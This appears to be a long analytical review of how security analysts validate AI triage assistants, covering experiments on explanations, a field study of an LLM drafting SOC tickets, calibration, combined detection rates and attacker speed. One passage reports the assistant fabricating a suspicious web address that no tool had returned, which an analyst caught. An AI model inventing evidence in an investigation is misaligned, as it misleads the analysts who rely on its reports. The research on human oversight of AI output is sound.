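| Explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Links | 73% | 68% |
| Explanation and links | 80% | 77% |

Explanations made people more likely to agree with an answer, whether it was right or wrong. Links to sources helped them tell right answers from wrong ones, but adding an explanation removed most of the protection the links gave against wrong answers. Between 22% and 28% of participants opened a link when they had one. Several wrote that the presence of links made an answer more credible, so some participants trusted sources they had not read.

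Explanations did expose some errors. The wrong answer about Brazil gave the country's population as about 213 million and the continent's as about 430 million, which is about half, not two thirds. Participants did better when an explanation contradicted itself like this. Readers can check an explanation that includes raw figures, at least when the check needs only arithmetic.

The participants were members of the public answering trivia, and Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people in a pilot had got wrong. Bare wrong answers probably won more agreement than bare right ones because many participants already believed them. The percentages are therefore weak evidence about analysts. The differences between formats are more likely to carry over, and they suggest putting the record in the report instead of behind a link. Analysts can still miss errors when they have the record, as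 46% of Bono's analysts missed an attack that the agent had wrongly cleared, even though the original email files were in an adjacent folder.

### What analysts kept in 108 tickets

The field study by Banstola and colleagues gives the most detailed picture of what analysts do with an assistant's work on real alerts. The fieldwork lasted 14 months, but analysts other than the two researchers used the assistant, called the Companion, only in the last four. The study covers the 108 tickets that six analysts ran through the Companion between 29 April and 31 July 2026. Three of the six handled 100 of those tickets.

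For each ticket, the researchers compared the Companion's draft with the analyst's closing report. They developed their categories on 30 tickets, then coded the other 78 independently and agreed on 99% of decisions. Analysts used the draft's text in 98 closing reports (91%), word for word in 35 and in part in 63. They filed the Companion's verdict on 72 tickets (67%) and kept its recommendation on 74 (69%). On the remaining 34, they deleted the proposed action and recommended none.

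The published counts also give a full breakdown of the verdicts.

| Companion's draft verdict | Tickets | Filed as benign | Filed as uncertain | Filed as malicious | Proposed action deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 38 | 38 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncertain | 40 | 26 | 12 | 2 | 24 |
| Malicious | 30 | 7 | 1 | 22 | 10 |

Analysts who deleted a proposed action still reused nearly all of the draft, with a median text similarity of 94%, compared with 97% for those who kept the recommendation. They accepted the Companion's account of what had happened but decided for themselves what to do. In two of the ten malicious cases, there was nothing left to do because someone had already disabled the user or the firewall had already dropped the traffic.

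Analysts changed 36 verdicts and made 34 of them less alarming. No analyst added an action or made one more severe. Because most alerts are harmless, careful analysts would often downgrade verdicts, but analysts who wanted to close tickets would do the same.

The deleted actions and changed verdicts are good evidence that analysts used their own judgement on drafts that called for a response. They don't show whether analysts did so on the 38 benign drafts, because analysts never overturned one and these drafts proposed no actions to delete.

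The analysts also removed the Companion's stated uncertainty from 26 reports and closed those tickets as benign. This may have been right each time, but a manager who reviewed the ticket later would see only a firm conclusion. The Companion's logs preserved the original wording, but only the research team could open them.

### Screenshots from the source

At first, the Companion reported its lookup results as text. The text was correct, but analysts were unwilling to accept it, and one insisted on querying every tool again by hand. Analysts had always attached screenshots of VirusTotal, the SIEM and other systems to their own reports, so the researchers had a browser on the server open the page behind each lookup and attach a screenshot to the draft. The model handled only text and could not have produced a screenshot, so an analyst who saw one knew that the page existed and what was on it.

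The first ticket with these screenshots dates from 28 May. Analysts used the Companion for three tickets in the four weeks before that and for 105 afterwards. In the last four weeks that the researchers tracked, they used it for 48% of the SOC's tickets. They kept all of its screenshots in 78 of the 105 later reports and some in another 17. Median text reuse rose from 50% to 97%. A report written from scratch also scores about 50%, because it mentions the same addresses and device names.

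The comparison of reuse rates is very weak evidence because it includes only three earlier tickets, and Banstola and colleagues present it as descriptive, not as a test. The growth in use is better evidence, but other things changed when the pictures were added. Analysts were learning the tool and writing their own instructions for it, the researchers introduced a new report layout in July, and one analyst left while another joined. Still, the researchers were working in the SOC and saw attitudes change when the pictures arrived, and the analysts had already said what bothered them about the text.

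The pictures also helped at least one analyst find a mistake in the investigation. The analyst told the Companion that its picture from Microsoft Defender showed no results because the query covered only one kind of log. A written statement that Defender had found nothing would have hidden that mistake.

An authentic screenshot can still mislead if the Companion looked up the wrong thing. In the only verdict disagreement that was clearly the Companion's fault, a computer had contacted a harmless service that reports a visitor's internet address. Password-stealing malware sometimes uses such services, so the alert included a link to one malware sample as background reading. The Companion looked up the sample on VirusTotal and reported it as if it had been found on the computer. A screenshot of that page would have been authentic and shown real malware. To spot the error, the analyst had to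 ask what connected the sample to the computer.

### Reuse is not the same as checking

Banstola and colleagues conclude that their observations seem to ease the concern that analysts will trust AI without verifying it. The high reuse rate doesn't support this conclusion, because a reused draft looks the same whether or not anyone examined it, as does a recorded approval.

Reuse also depended heavily on layout. Median reuse was 70% under the original instructions and 94% under a revised version that changed only how the report looked. It reached 98% when analysts wrote their own instructions. Some of the increase may reflect which analysts wrote instructions and for which tickets. But if a new layout can raise reuse, then reuse partly measures whether a draft is ready to file.

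The study also can't show how often the filed verdicts were right. Analysts chose which alerts to give the Companion and may have picked ones they expected it to handle well. They read its reasoning before they decided, so their agreement with it was not independent. Nobody reinvestigated the tickets to check the verdicts. Banstola and colleagues acknowledge all of this and suggest hiring outside analysts to redo some of the cases.

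Other traces in the tickets are more informative. Analysts added at least one screenshot of their own to 51 of the 108 reports, so someone had probably opened a source system in those cases. In 12 tickets, they supplied details about a device, user or message that the Companion's tools had failed to find. They sent the Companion a further message in only 17 tickets, and six of these follow-ups were requests for raw evidence.

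In one ticket, the Companion made up a suspicious web address in exactly the format that the alert described. The address appeared neither in the alert nor in any search result, and the analyst discovered the fabrication by asking where it had come from. The researchers compared all 108 transcripts with the tool results and found no other fabrication. It is encouraging that the analyst caught the only fabrication found, but one case is too few to establish how often analysts catch them.

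The timing records do not settle the question either, because nobody recorded how long analysts spent reading. The median ticket took 11.5 minutes from loading to closing, and the fastest took 2.2, but those times include the Companion's running time and any interruptions. Analysts also had reason to be cautious, because they were using the tool at their own risk, without official approval from management. But by the final two weeks, one of the heaviest users told the researchers, "I don't work tickets without the Companion."

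### Tunnel alerts and local knowledge

Fifteen of the 26 tickets that went from uncertain to benign came from a single detection rule for Cloudflare tunnels, which let people reach a program on a private computer from the internet. A default tunnel has an address made of four common words joined by hyphens. Programmers use tunnels to show each other unfinished work, and attackers use them to control computers they have broken into. The alert includes a reference to BlueAlpha, a group that uses tunnels for attacks, and a request for the SOC to confirm that the traffic is legitimate.

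The Companion had data on the connection but could not judge how unusual it was, so it labelled these alerts uncertain. The analysts knew that students run their own devices on the university network and that it is ordinary for a student to use a tunnel. Banstola and colleagues attribute the Companion's uncertainty to a missing prior, the background rate of harmless tunnels, rather than to faulty reasoning.

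The analyst contributes knowledge of the network here, since an office network with no students might call for the opposite verdict. But a low background rate of attacks only makes an attack unlikely in each case. It doesn't help distinguish an attacker's tunnel from a student's. To tell them apart, someone has to find out whose device it is and what is running on it. Closing the fifteenth tunnel alert because the first fourteen seemed harmless is a reasonable bet, but it becomes safer only if someone investigated some of those fourteen.

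The SOC can compare knowledge about a particular event, such as a conference abroad, with the country of the login, and the two may or may not match.

A SOC can also write local knowledge into the tool's instructions so that analysts don't have to explain it on every ticket. One analyst told the Companion that everything ending in the university's domain was not malicious. That is usually true, but an intruder who has taken over a university server would also be using such an address. A broad instruction like this produces benign drafts for alerts that the tool would otherwise have left uncertain, and the analysts in this study did not change any of the benign drafts.

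### Explanations in security tasks

*Too Much to Trust?* (Rastogi, Pant and colleagues, 2025) may be a reason for alarm about explained verdicts. Based on a survey of 248 SOC professionals and interviews with 24, the paper reports that participants were consistently willing to accept explained AI output even when it was less accurate, as long as the explanation seemed relevant and backed by evidence.

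The finding concerns what analysts say they would accept, because survey respondents saw pictures of dashboards and stated their preferences, and interviewees gave opinions. The researchers did not observe analysts approving wrong verdicts because of a good explanation, which would have been among the most important results on human validation. One interviewee reasoned that extra information that was right 60% of the time would save time in 60% of cases. The interviewee also assumed that analysts would learn to recognise the other cases, which is doubtful.

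In a pilot in the same paper, Rastogi and colleagues compared a basic display with one that adapts its explanations to the analyst's role. With the adaptive display, average triage time for ten alerts fell from 4.1 to 3.3 minutes, and participants' trust matched the model's confidence 82% of the time, up from 64%. The closer match is an improvement only if the model's confidence is justified. Rastogi and colleagues do not report the number of participants or how many verdicts were right.

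The interviews are more useful for showing what analysts want. Most asked for the suspicious indicators and a next step, and few wanted charts of which features influenced the model. One complained that a popular detection product lacked "the organizational perspective", which is another form of the Companion's problem with tunnels.

Rajhans (2025), in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, measured the accuracy of triage decisions with four styles of explanation. Twelve security analysts and 12 graduate students each triaged 16 simulated alerts, four with each style. Accuracy was 65% with only a confidence display, 71% with a short written rationale, and 78% with a counterfactual, which states what would have changed the recommendation, such as the address not being on a list of known threats. Accuracy was highest, at 82%, with a confidence bar and an optional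 rationale.

The ranking is plausible, since a counterfactual gives a fact that someone can look up. Some novices accepted the written rationales uncritically, much as in the trivia experiment. But each percentage is based on 96 decisions, so the best and worst styles differ by only about 17 decisions. Half of the participants were students, and Rajhans works for Palo Alto Networks, a security vendor. The paper also does not report results separately for wrong recommendations, so the more accurate groups may simply have followed good advice more often. Participants spent an average of 17 to 21 seconds on an alert, which leaves no time to consult another system.

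### What a confidence figure means

Many tools attach a percentage to their verdicts. The figure is calibrated if it matches how often the tool is right. Suppose an assistant marks 200 alerts as 95% likely to be benign. If the figure is calibrated, about ten of them are attacks. If 30 are attacks, the tool is overconfident, and the figure should have been 85%. A SOC can check calibration only by determining which alerts in a sample were attacks, and the sample must include alerts it has closed.

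Even a calibrated figure does not tell the analyst what to do, because a missed attack costs more than a needless investigation. Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, use a standard formula for the probability of attack above which investigating is cheaper on average:

threshold = cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

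If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for investigating an alert is a 1 ÷ 11, or about 9%, chance that it is malicious. An alert that is 80% likely to be benign is therefore worth investigating, because closing it has an expected loss of 0.2 × 10 = 2, compared with 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for investigating it. For a serious intrusion, a ratio of ten is probably far too low. At a ratio of 1,000, the threshold drops to about 0.1%, and the SOC should investigate even an alert that is 99% likely to be benign, if it has the staff.

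Like precision, calibration depends on the base rate, so it can fail when a tool moves to a new customer. Suppose a vendor calibrates a tool on data where one alert in ten is an attack, and the tool gives an alert a 90% probability of being an attack. At a SOC where only one alert in 1,000 is an attack, the same evidence implies a probability of about 7.5%, assuming that attacks look the same in both places and so do harmless alerts.

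Chowdhury and Tanvir tested their method on a public set of network records, with simulated analysts instead of people, and found that badly presented confidence greatly increases missed attacks. The simulated analyst with the poor display was bound to miss more, because it escalated only alerts that scored at least 70%, while the baseline used a threshold of 50%. The formula is sound regardless of the simulation's results, but how real analysts respond to calibrated figures remains an open question.

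A confidence figure is still a claim about a group of similar alerts, so the analyst cannot use it to identify which ten of the 200 are attacks. It helps the analyst decide where to spend time, but they then need the logs to check individual alerts.

### Facts missing from a summary

Banstola and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Diana Kramer and colleagues tested LLM-written incident summaries with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents. Summaries the model wrote alone often omitted critical details or contained factual errors. When analysts and the model wrote them together, the work took less effort and the summaries were more readable and consistent.

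Omissions are harder to catch than errors. If a summary gives the wrong time for a login, a reader can check it against the log, but if it leaves out a second compromised account, it contains no statement about that account to check. Screenshots do not solve this, because the tool captures only the pages it opens. An analyst who worked on the incident may remember the second account, but someone approving a tool's recommendation usually first learns of the case from the summary.

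Showing the analyst the search as well as its results is a partial remedy. The Companion displays every step, query and raw response as it runs and keeps them afterwards, so an analyst can see that it searched the sign-in records but never opened the mailbox. Few people will read a full transcript for each alert. A short list would be quicker to check if it gave each source, the period searched and the number of results, with a separate line for sources that did not respond. Ordinary software should compile the list from the tool's activity log, because a model that skipped the mailbox could also omit that fact from its report. The analyst would still need to know that attackers who take over an email account often create forwarding rules in the mailbox, because otherwise a list without the mailbox would look complete.

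## How accurate the analyst and the tool are together

If nobody notices that the tool never searched the mailbox, one attack succeeds. To judge human validation as a safeguard, a SOC also needs to know how often this happens across all the attacks it faces, and whether an analyst or a tool alone would do better than the two together. Three rates are enough for a rough answer.

### A model with three rates

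Let r be the tool's recall, the share of attacks that it flags. Let a be the chance that the analyst also flags an attack the tool flagged, and b the chance that the analyst flags an attack the tool cleared. If the analyst reviews every verdict and has the final say, the share of attacks caught is:

recall with full review = r × a + (1 − r) × b

If the SOC closes benign verdicts automatically, nobody sees the attacks that the tool cleared, and only the first term remains:

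recall with automatic closing = r × a

*Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi, 2003) applies the same equation, written in terms of failures, to doctors who read breast X-rays with a computer aid that marks suspicious areas. It emphasizes the gap between a and b, which would be zero if the person did equally well whether the tool was right or wrong. In Bono's phishing trial, analysts who saw the agent's verdicts found 88% of the attacks the agent caught (a = 0.88) and 54% of those it missed (b = 0.54). The control group found 82% and 83% of the same two sets.

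Bono built the queues to imitate a tool with 80% recall. With full review, the analyst and tool together catch 0.8 × 0.88 + 0.2 × 0.54, or about 81% of attacks. With automatic closing they catch 0.8 × 0.88, or 70%. Analysts without the tool catch 0.8 × 0.82 + 0.2 × 0.83, or 82%. The table repeats the calculation for better tools, assuming the analysts' rates stay the same.

| Share of attacks caught | Tool recall 80% | Tool recall 95% | Tool recall 99% |
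|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst without the tool | 82% | 82% | 82% |
| Analyst reviews every verdict | 81% | 86% | 88% |
| Analyst reviews only malicious verdicts | 70% | 84% | 87% |
| Tool acts on its own verdicts | 80% | 95% | 99% |

At 80% recall, the tool does not help analysts catch more attacks, and automatically closing the alerts it labels benign lowers the share of attacks caught by about 12 percentage points compared with having no tool. After adjusting for experience, Bono reports a smaller loss of 4 points, which is not statistically significant, and concludes that the productivity gains do not reduce protection. This conclusion is too strong, because the reported p-value is also compatible with a loss of about 15 points.

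Adding an analyst to the better tools lowers recall. The analyst catches some of the attacks that the tool cleared, but also dismisses 12% of the attacks that it correctly flagged. At the trial's rates, these dismissals outnumber the extra catches once the tool's recall passes 82%. If a tool already catches 95% of attacks, the analyst would have to confirm more than 97% of its correct malicious verdicts to raise recall. However, recall doesn't account for false alarms, and a tool acting alone acts on every one of them.

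### Why two error rates cannot be multiplied

At the trial's rates, with full review, an attack gets past both the tool and the analyst 19% of the time. This is about five times the 3.6% that a vendor might calculate by multiplying the tool's 20% miss rate by the analyst's 18%.

About half of the 19% (9.6 points) comes from attacks that the tool flagged and the analyst dismissed. Multiplying the two error rates leaves these out, because it assumes that an attack is stopped if either the tool or the analyst catches it. Under a human-validation rule, the analyst's decision overrides the tool's, so a correct flag helps only if the analyst agrees with it. The other 9.2 points come from attacks that the tool cleared and the analyst then missed. After seeing the tool's wrong verdict, analysts missed 46% of the attacks it had cleared, whereas the multiplication uses the rate at which they miss attacks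 unaided.

Even if neither problem existed, multiplying the two miss rates would be safe only if the tool and the analyst found different attacks difficult. Suppose that 80% of attacks are obvious and 20% are subtle. The tool misses 5% of the obvious ones and 80% of the subtle ones, or 20% overall. The analyst misses 5% and 70%, or 18% overall. They work separately, and either can raise the alarm. Obvious attacks that both miss make up 0.2% of all attacks (0.8 × 0.05 × 0.05), and subtle attacks that both miss make up 11.2% (0.2 × 0.8 × 0.7). The total is 11.4%, about three times the 3.6% obtained by multiplying the overall rates.

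The phishing trial could not show this effect, because Bono made the planted misses from attacks that the agent had caught. A mammography study, *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004), measured shared difficulty and over-reliance together. In it, 20 film readers read 60 cases with a tool's marks, and 19 others read the same cases without them. The cases included 30 cancers, 20 of which the tool had failed to mark correctly.

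| Cancers, by what the tool did | Caught by readers without the tool | Caught by readers with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Marked in the right place | 90% | 81% |
| Marked only in the wrong place | 66% | 53% |
| Not marked at all | 46% | 21% |

Readers who never saw the marks caught 90% of the cancers that the tool had marked correctly but only 46% of those it had left unmarked. The tool could not have influenced these readers, so the unmarked cancers were harder for people too. Readers who did see the marks caught only 21% of the unmarked cancers. This further drop fits over-reliance, since these readers knew the tool and may have taken a lack of marks as reassurance. Six of the cancers were probably invisible on the films, but the difference between the groups remained without them (54% against 33%). Alberdi and colleagues did not assign readers to the two groups at random, which leaves some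 doubt about the cause of the difference.

If alert triage is similar, b for real misses is well below 0.54. If b is 0.21, full review with an 80% tool would catch 75% of attacks instead of 81%. A SOC cannot calculate this combined rate from the vendor's recall figure and its own analysts' recall, because neither shows which attacks both the tool and the analysts miss. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) proposes that hospitals audit clinicians' and models' errors on the same cases, which, to its authors' knowledge, current reporting standards for clinical AI do not require. A SOC could do the same with closed incidents.

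A person may still be a more independent check than another model. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) compared people and four AI models at detecting synthetic images in legal evidence. Correlations between models in which images they judged correctly were 0.66 to 0.84, where 1 means that both were right and wrong on exactly the same images. Correlations between people and any one model were 0.26 to 0.34. Security logs are different from images, but the result is a reason to be cautious about replacing the analyst with a second model.

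### The price of reviewing benign verdicts

If a company's staff report 1,000 suspicious emails a day and 20 are attacks, a tool with 80% recall flags 16 of the attacks. If 80% of its malicious verdicts are right, it also flags four harmless emails. It clears the other 980, including four attacks.

In the trial, analysts with the agent spent 2.8 minutes on each malicious email and 1.8 minutes on each harmless one. Bono's table mislabels these figures as seconds.

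Reviewing the 980 cleared emails at 1.8 minutes each takes 29 hours a day, about half the capacity of the seven-person team described earlier. This review finds 54% of the four attacks the tool missed, or about two, so each extra attack takes nearly 14 hours to find. Reviewing the 20 flagged emails takes under an hour and confirms 14 attacks, which is four minutes per confirmed attack.

| Tool's recall | Attacks cleared per day | Found by reviewing all cleared mail | Analyst hours per extra attack found |
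|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 2.2 | 14 |
| 95% | 1 | 0.54 | 54 |
| 99% | 0.2 | 0.11 | 270 |

The estimate of b comes from 56 analysts who each judged one planted miss, so the 14 hours could be anywhere from 11 to 18.

Review also creates false alarms. Analysts who saw the agent's verdicts flagged 14% of the harmless emails that it had correctly cleared. On this company's mail, that would be about 137 false alarms a day, or 63 for every extra attack caught. Both the false alarm rate and b would probably be lower, because attacks are much rarer in this company's mail than in the trial's queue.

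Bono concludes that reviewing the agent's benign verdicts offers minimal protection. If the tool has 80% recall, this is wrong about missed attacks, because reviewing all those verdicts reduces them from about six a day to four. The conclusion is much more convincing as a claim about how best to use analysts' time. Full review is worthwhile only if a SOC values each extra detection at more than 14 hours of work plus the time spent on false alarms, which is plausible for stolen administrator passwords but not for ordinary scams. At 95% recall, the case for full review is weak unless a single miss could be disastrous.

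Reviewing only the doubtful verdicts might take far less time. If half of the missed attacks were among the tenth of cleared emails where the tool's confidence was lowest, reviewing that tenth would take three hours and find about one attack a day. Evidence that the tool's confidence can pick out its errors is mixed. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), a study of fact-checking, unaided people judged 69.3% of the low-confidence cases correctly and the model 60%, so sending those cases to people helped. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) covered a wider range of tasks and found that the model was about as confident when wrong as when right. Choosing between human and AI answers by confidence raised accuracy only from 68.9% to 69.3%.

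### How many mistaken actions approval stops

Approval also has to stop needless containment. When the agent wrongly flagged a harmless email, 46% of the analysts rejected the verdict. If analysts treat proposed actions the same way, they will reject a little under half of the mistaken ones and 12% of the correct ones. The number of mistaken actions stopped for each correct one blocked therefore depends on the tool's precision.

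| Share of proposed actions that are correct | Mistaken actions stopped, per 100 proposals | Correct actions blocked, per 100 proposals |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 41 of 90 | 1 of 10 |
| 50% | 23 of 50 | 6 of 50 |
| 80% | 9 of 20 | 10 of 80 |
| 95% | 2 of 5 | 11 of 95 |

Requiring an analyst's approval is clearly worthwhile when the tool is imprecise. At 80% precision, the analyst blocks about as many correct actions as mistaken ones, so approval is worthwhile only if a needless shutdown does more harm than failing to stop an attack. At 95%, a needless shutdown would have to do about five times as much harm. That may be true of isolating a payroll server, but it is unlikely to be true of quarantining one email.

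A second approver would be of limited help. If two analysts decided independently and both had to approve an action, they would stop 71% of mistaken actions but also block 23% of correct ones. In practice, their decisions would not be independent, because the same suspicious-looking email would probably mislead both, as it misled about half of the control group.

The trial's results may not fully apply to containment. The analysts were classifying emails, and someone about to disconnect a server may check more carefully. A rejection also may not be final, since the analyst can ask for more evidence and approve the proposal an hour later.

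### Setting the tool for the pair

Signal detection theory separates two properties of a detector that together determine these rates, its sensitivity and its threshold. Sensitivity, written d′, is how well the detector distinguishes attacks from harmless events. It is the distance between the average scores of attacks and harmless events, measured in standard deviations. The threshold is the score above which the detector raises an alarm. Lowering it catches more attacks but also causes more false alarms.

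Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, applied the theory to flight decks and power plants, where an automatic alarm alerts a person who then examines the evidence. They treated the alarm and the person as two detectors receiving noisy, partly correlated information. Designers usually choose the threshold that gives the alarm the best balance of hits and false alarms on its own. Sorkin and Woods showed that this threshold is not the best for the two together, and that the right choice depends on the person's workload.

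Suppose the company lowers its email tool's threshold, so that it flags 19 of the 20 attacks but also 100 harmless emails. On its own, the tool is now much worse, making 101 errors a day instead of eight. The analysts have 119 emails to review instead of 20, which takes about four and a half hours longer, but they catch 16.7 attacks instead of 14.1. Catching each extra attack takes under two hours of review, compared with 14 hours if they review all the cleared mail. The gain would shrink if analysts became quicker to dismiss flags once most were false, an interaction Sorkin and Woods warn about.

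How much the person can add also depends on how sensitive the person and the alarm each are. Meyer and Kuchar (2020) calculated the best possible result when a person combines their own evidence with a yes-or-no alarm, in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*. If both have a sensitivity of 1, the pair can reach 1.3, which with a balanced threshold raises the share of events classified correctly from 69% to 74%. If the alarm's sensitivity is 2 and the person's is 1, the pair can reach only 2.06, which raises accuracy from 84% to 85%.

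These figures assume that the person and the alarm have unrelated evidence and that the person gives the alarm exactly the right weight. Meyer and Kuchar cite experiments in which people usually gave too little weight to good aids and too much to useless ones. When the alarm is very good, the person's opinion can add almost nothing, so slight overconfidence is enough to make the pair worse than the alarm alone.

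### What experiments on human-AI pairs have found

On average, experiments in many fields match this prediction. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. They measured differences between groups in standard deviations, using Hedges' g, where 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one. People with AI did considerably better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (g = −0.23). The loss was slightly larger (g = −0.27) for decisions between fixed options, which include triage verdicts.

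When people outperformed the AI, the combination did better than either alone (g = 0.46), but when the AI outperformed people, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). One of the pooled studies used the same design for several tasks and found both patterns. In classifying birds, people alone scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55%, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

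As with the hotel reviews, analysts in the phishing trial did better with the agent than without it, but worse than the agent alone. The trial's published rates imply that, over the whole 25-email queue, analysts were right on 68% of emails without the agent and 83% with it. The agent alone was right on 92%, because Bono had planted two errors in each queue.

In more than 95% of the systems that the meta-analysis covers, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's advice, as in a SOC with human validation. Its average result is still not enough to decide what a particular SOC should do, because results varied widely between experiments and most experiments measured accuracy without weighing the harm of a missed attack against that of a needless lockout. A SOC may also have legal or safety reasons not to let the tool act alone. The relevant comparison is then between an analyst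 with the tool and one without it, and the tool helps.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the work for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the numbers. Across 1,955 results in 420 papers, people again did better with AI than without it (g = 0.53). In the 171 results that also tested the AI alone, people and AI together again did worse than whichever was better alone (−0.35). The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, and the results mix speed, accuracy and creative quality. Still, the analysis reaches the same conclusion from a nearly separate set of studies of newer systems.

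In the newer analysis, combinations of people and AI did better when each handled a different part of the task than when both judged the whole task. In SOC triage, for example, the tool could gather the evidence and the analyst could give the verdict. The association is exploratory, since studies that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

### How much of the decision is the analyst's

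Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer developed a measure of how much a person contributes to the outcomes of a shared system. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, call it causal responsibility, as distinct from the duties that an organisation assigns to someone. It relies on entropy (H), a measure of how uncertain an outcome is. If X is the person's decision and Y is the tool's verdict, then:

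responsibility = H(X given Y) ÷ H(X)

The analyst's responsibility is the share of the uncertainty about the decision that remains once the tool's verdict is known. Suppose a tool flags half of the cases. If the analyst always agrees, anyone who knows the verdict also knows the decision, so the analyst's responsibility is 0%. If the analyst agrees 90% of the time with either verdict, responsibility is 47%, and at 99% agreement it drops to 8%. An analyst who decides without regard to the tool has a responsibility of 100%.

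Douer and Meyer calculated what a perfectly rational person would do, given the person's sensitivity and the automation's. When the automation was more than twice as sensitive as the person, the person's responsibility fell below 20%, and when it was more than three times as sensitive, responsibility approached zero. A rational person should nearly always follow such a tool, so the authority to reject its recommendations changes hardly any outcomes. Douer and Meyer therefore call simple demands to keep a human in the loop potentially "misleading and futile".

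In practice, people keep somewhat more of the decision than they should. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) reports two laboratory experiments in which the model predicted both participants' measured responsibility and how responsible they felt. The exception was participants who were poor at the task and had a much better tool. They relied on it too little. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) adds measures of responsibility for a single past event, which an incident review could use.

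The measure counts analysts' influence on decisions, whether or not it improves them. An analyst who decided every alert by coin toss would score 100%. In the phishing trial, the analysts who saw the verdicts score about 74%, but more than four in five of their reversals of benign verdicts were false alarms. A low score is also ambiguous, because analysts may or may not have checked the verdicts they accepted. In the university SOC, analysts filed all 38 of the Companion's benign drafts as benign, so the verdict alone predicted the outcome.

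### What remains for the reviewer as tools improve

As the tool's recall approaches 100%, recall with full review approaches a, which was 88% in the trial. Even with a perfect tool, 12% would still be missed, because the analyst would dismiss that share of correct warnings. Strigini and colleagues illustrate this limit with invented but realistic figures for cancer screening. In their example, the reader and tool together miss 18.9% of cancers. Making the tool ten times as reliable on easy cases, which are 90% of the total, lowers this only to 18.7%, because readers already do nearly as well on those cases without the tool. The same improvement on the difficult 10% lowers it to 17.1%, and even a tool that never failed would leave 16.6%.

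A more accurate tool also leaves the reviewer fewer errors to catch. If the reviewer still catches 54% of the tool's misses (b = 0.54), reviewing benign verdicts adds 11 percentage points of recall to a tool with 80% recall, but half a point to one with 99%. b probably falls too, because the remaining errors are rarer and likely to be difficult for people as well.

A study by Xu and colleagues suggests that people may add little to an AI's accuracy. On 1,586 questions covering knowledge, long documents and deception, people were right and the AI wrong only 8.9% of the time. The participants were online volunteers, so experts might have added more. But the model, GPT-5-mini, was small, and a stronger one would have left people less to add. When participants saw the model's two most likely answers to the questions where its confidence was lowest, their accuracy rose from 28% to 38%, mainly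 because they adopted its correct suggestions. They did not get significantly better at the questions it had got wrong.

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, call this the "dominance trap". They prove that a pair can outperform both of its members only if each corrects enough of the other's errors. In seven clinical case studies, they found that people can end up correcting fewer of the AI's errors when it is much more accurate than they are. They also found that a pair can do better than either member despite automation bias, if the two tend to fail on different cases. An analyst who knows that the finance team is abroad, or who can phone the accountant, has evidence that the tool lacks and may keep catching its errors after it gets better at reading logs.

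Average recall also hides the case where a reviewer is most valuable. A tool that catches 99% of attacks overall may miss every email in a new campaign because they all use a trick it does not recognise. Suppose such a campaign sends 100 emails and analysts review a random 5% of everything the tool clears, which takes about an hour and a half a day. If they recognise 54% of the attacks they see, they have about a 94% chance of catching at least one, which is enough to start a search for the rest. If they recognise only 21%, the chance is about 65%. Random review works here because the tool makes the same error on many emails, giving analysts many chances to catch one. A single, carefully targeted email would have only a 5% chance of reaching an analyst.

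## The delay that approval adds and when tools may act first

An analyst can judge an attack correctly but too late, because the intruder keeps working while the recommendation is waiting for approval. How much this delay matters depends on how fast intruders move, how long the SOC takes to respond, and how much harm a mistaken containment would do.

### How fast intruders move

An intrusion begins with entry, for example a sign-in with a stolen password. The intruder then usually moves to other systems in search of valuable data or wider permissions, and finally steals data, encrypts files or both. The newest figures on the speed of these steps come from security companies that investigate such attacks. CrowdStrike (2026) and ReliaQuest's *Threat actors achieve lateral movement in as little as 4 minutes* (2026) measure how quickly intruders move to other systems. Palo Alto Networks' *Global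 Incident Response Report 2026* (2026), based on more than 750 major incidents, measures how quickly they steal data.

| Interval | Time | Kind of figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry to other systems | 29 minutes | Mean, criminal attacks, 2025 | CrowdStrike |
| Entry to other systems | 34 minutes | Mean, 2025 | ReliaQuest |
| Entry to other systems | 27 seconds | Record, 2025 | CrowdStrike |
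| Entry to data theft | 2 days | Median, 2025 | Palo Alto Networks |
| Entry to data theft | 72 minutes or less | Fastest quarter, 2025 | Palo Alto Networks |
| Entry to data theft | 4 minutes | One case, 2025 | CrowdStrike |

The fastest attacks are getting faster. In 2024, the fastest quarter of Palo Alto Networks' cases took up to 285 minutes, about four times as long as in 2025. In a later report, CrowdStrike (2026) described a criminal group that went from taking over an account to stealing data in under five minutes, close to the time in the accountant's case. But the fastest cases show only what is possible, and all three companies sell faster response. Palo Alto Networks' investigators also join a case only once it is serious enough for the SOC to call for help, so their figures leave out attacks that a SOC stopped early.

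Some criminals specialise in breaking in and then pass the access to another group, which may deploy ransomware. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), the annual report of Google's incident-response company Mandiant, found that the median time between entry and hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, mainly because the first group now installs the second group's software during the break-in. Hand-offs appeared in only 9% of Mandiant's 2025 investigations, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. At the time of the hand-off, the second group has access but has not yet done any damage.

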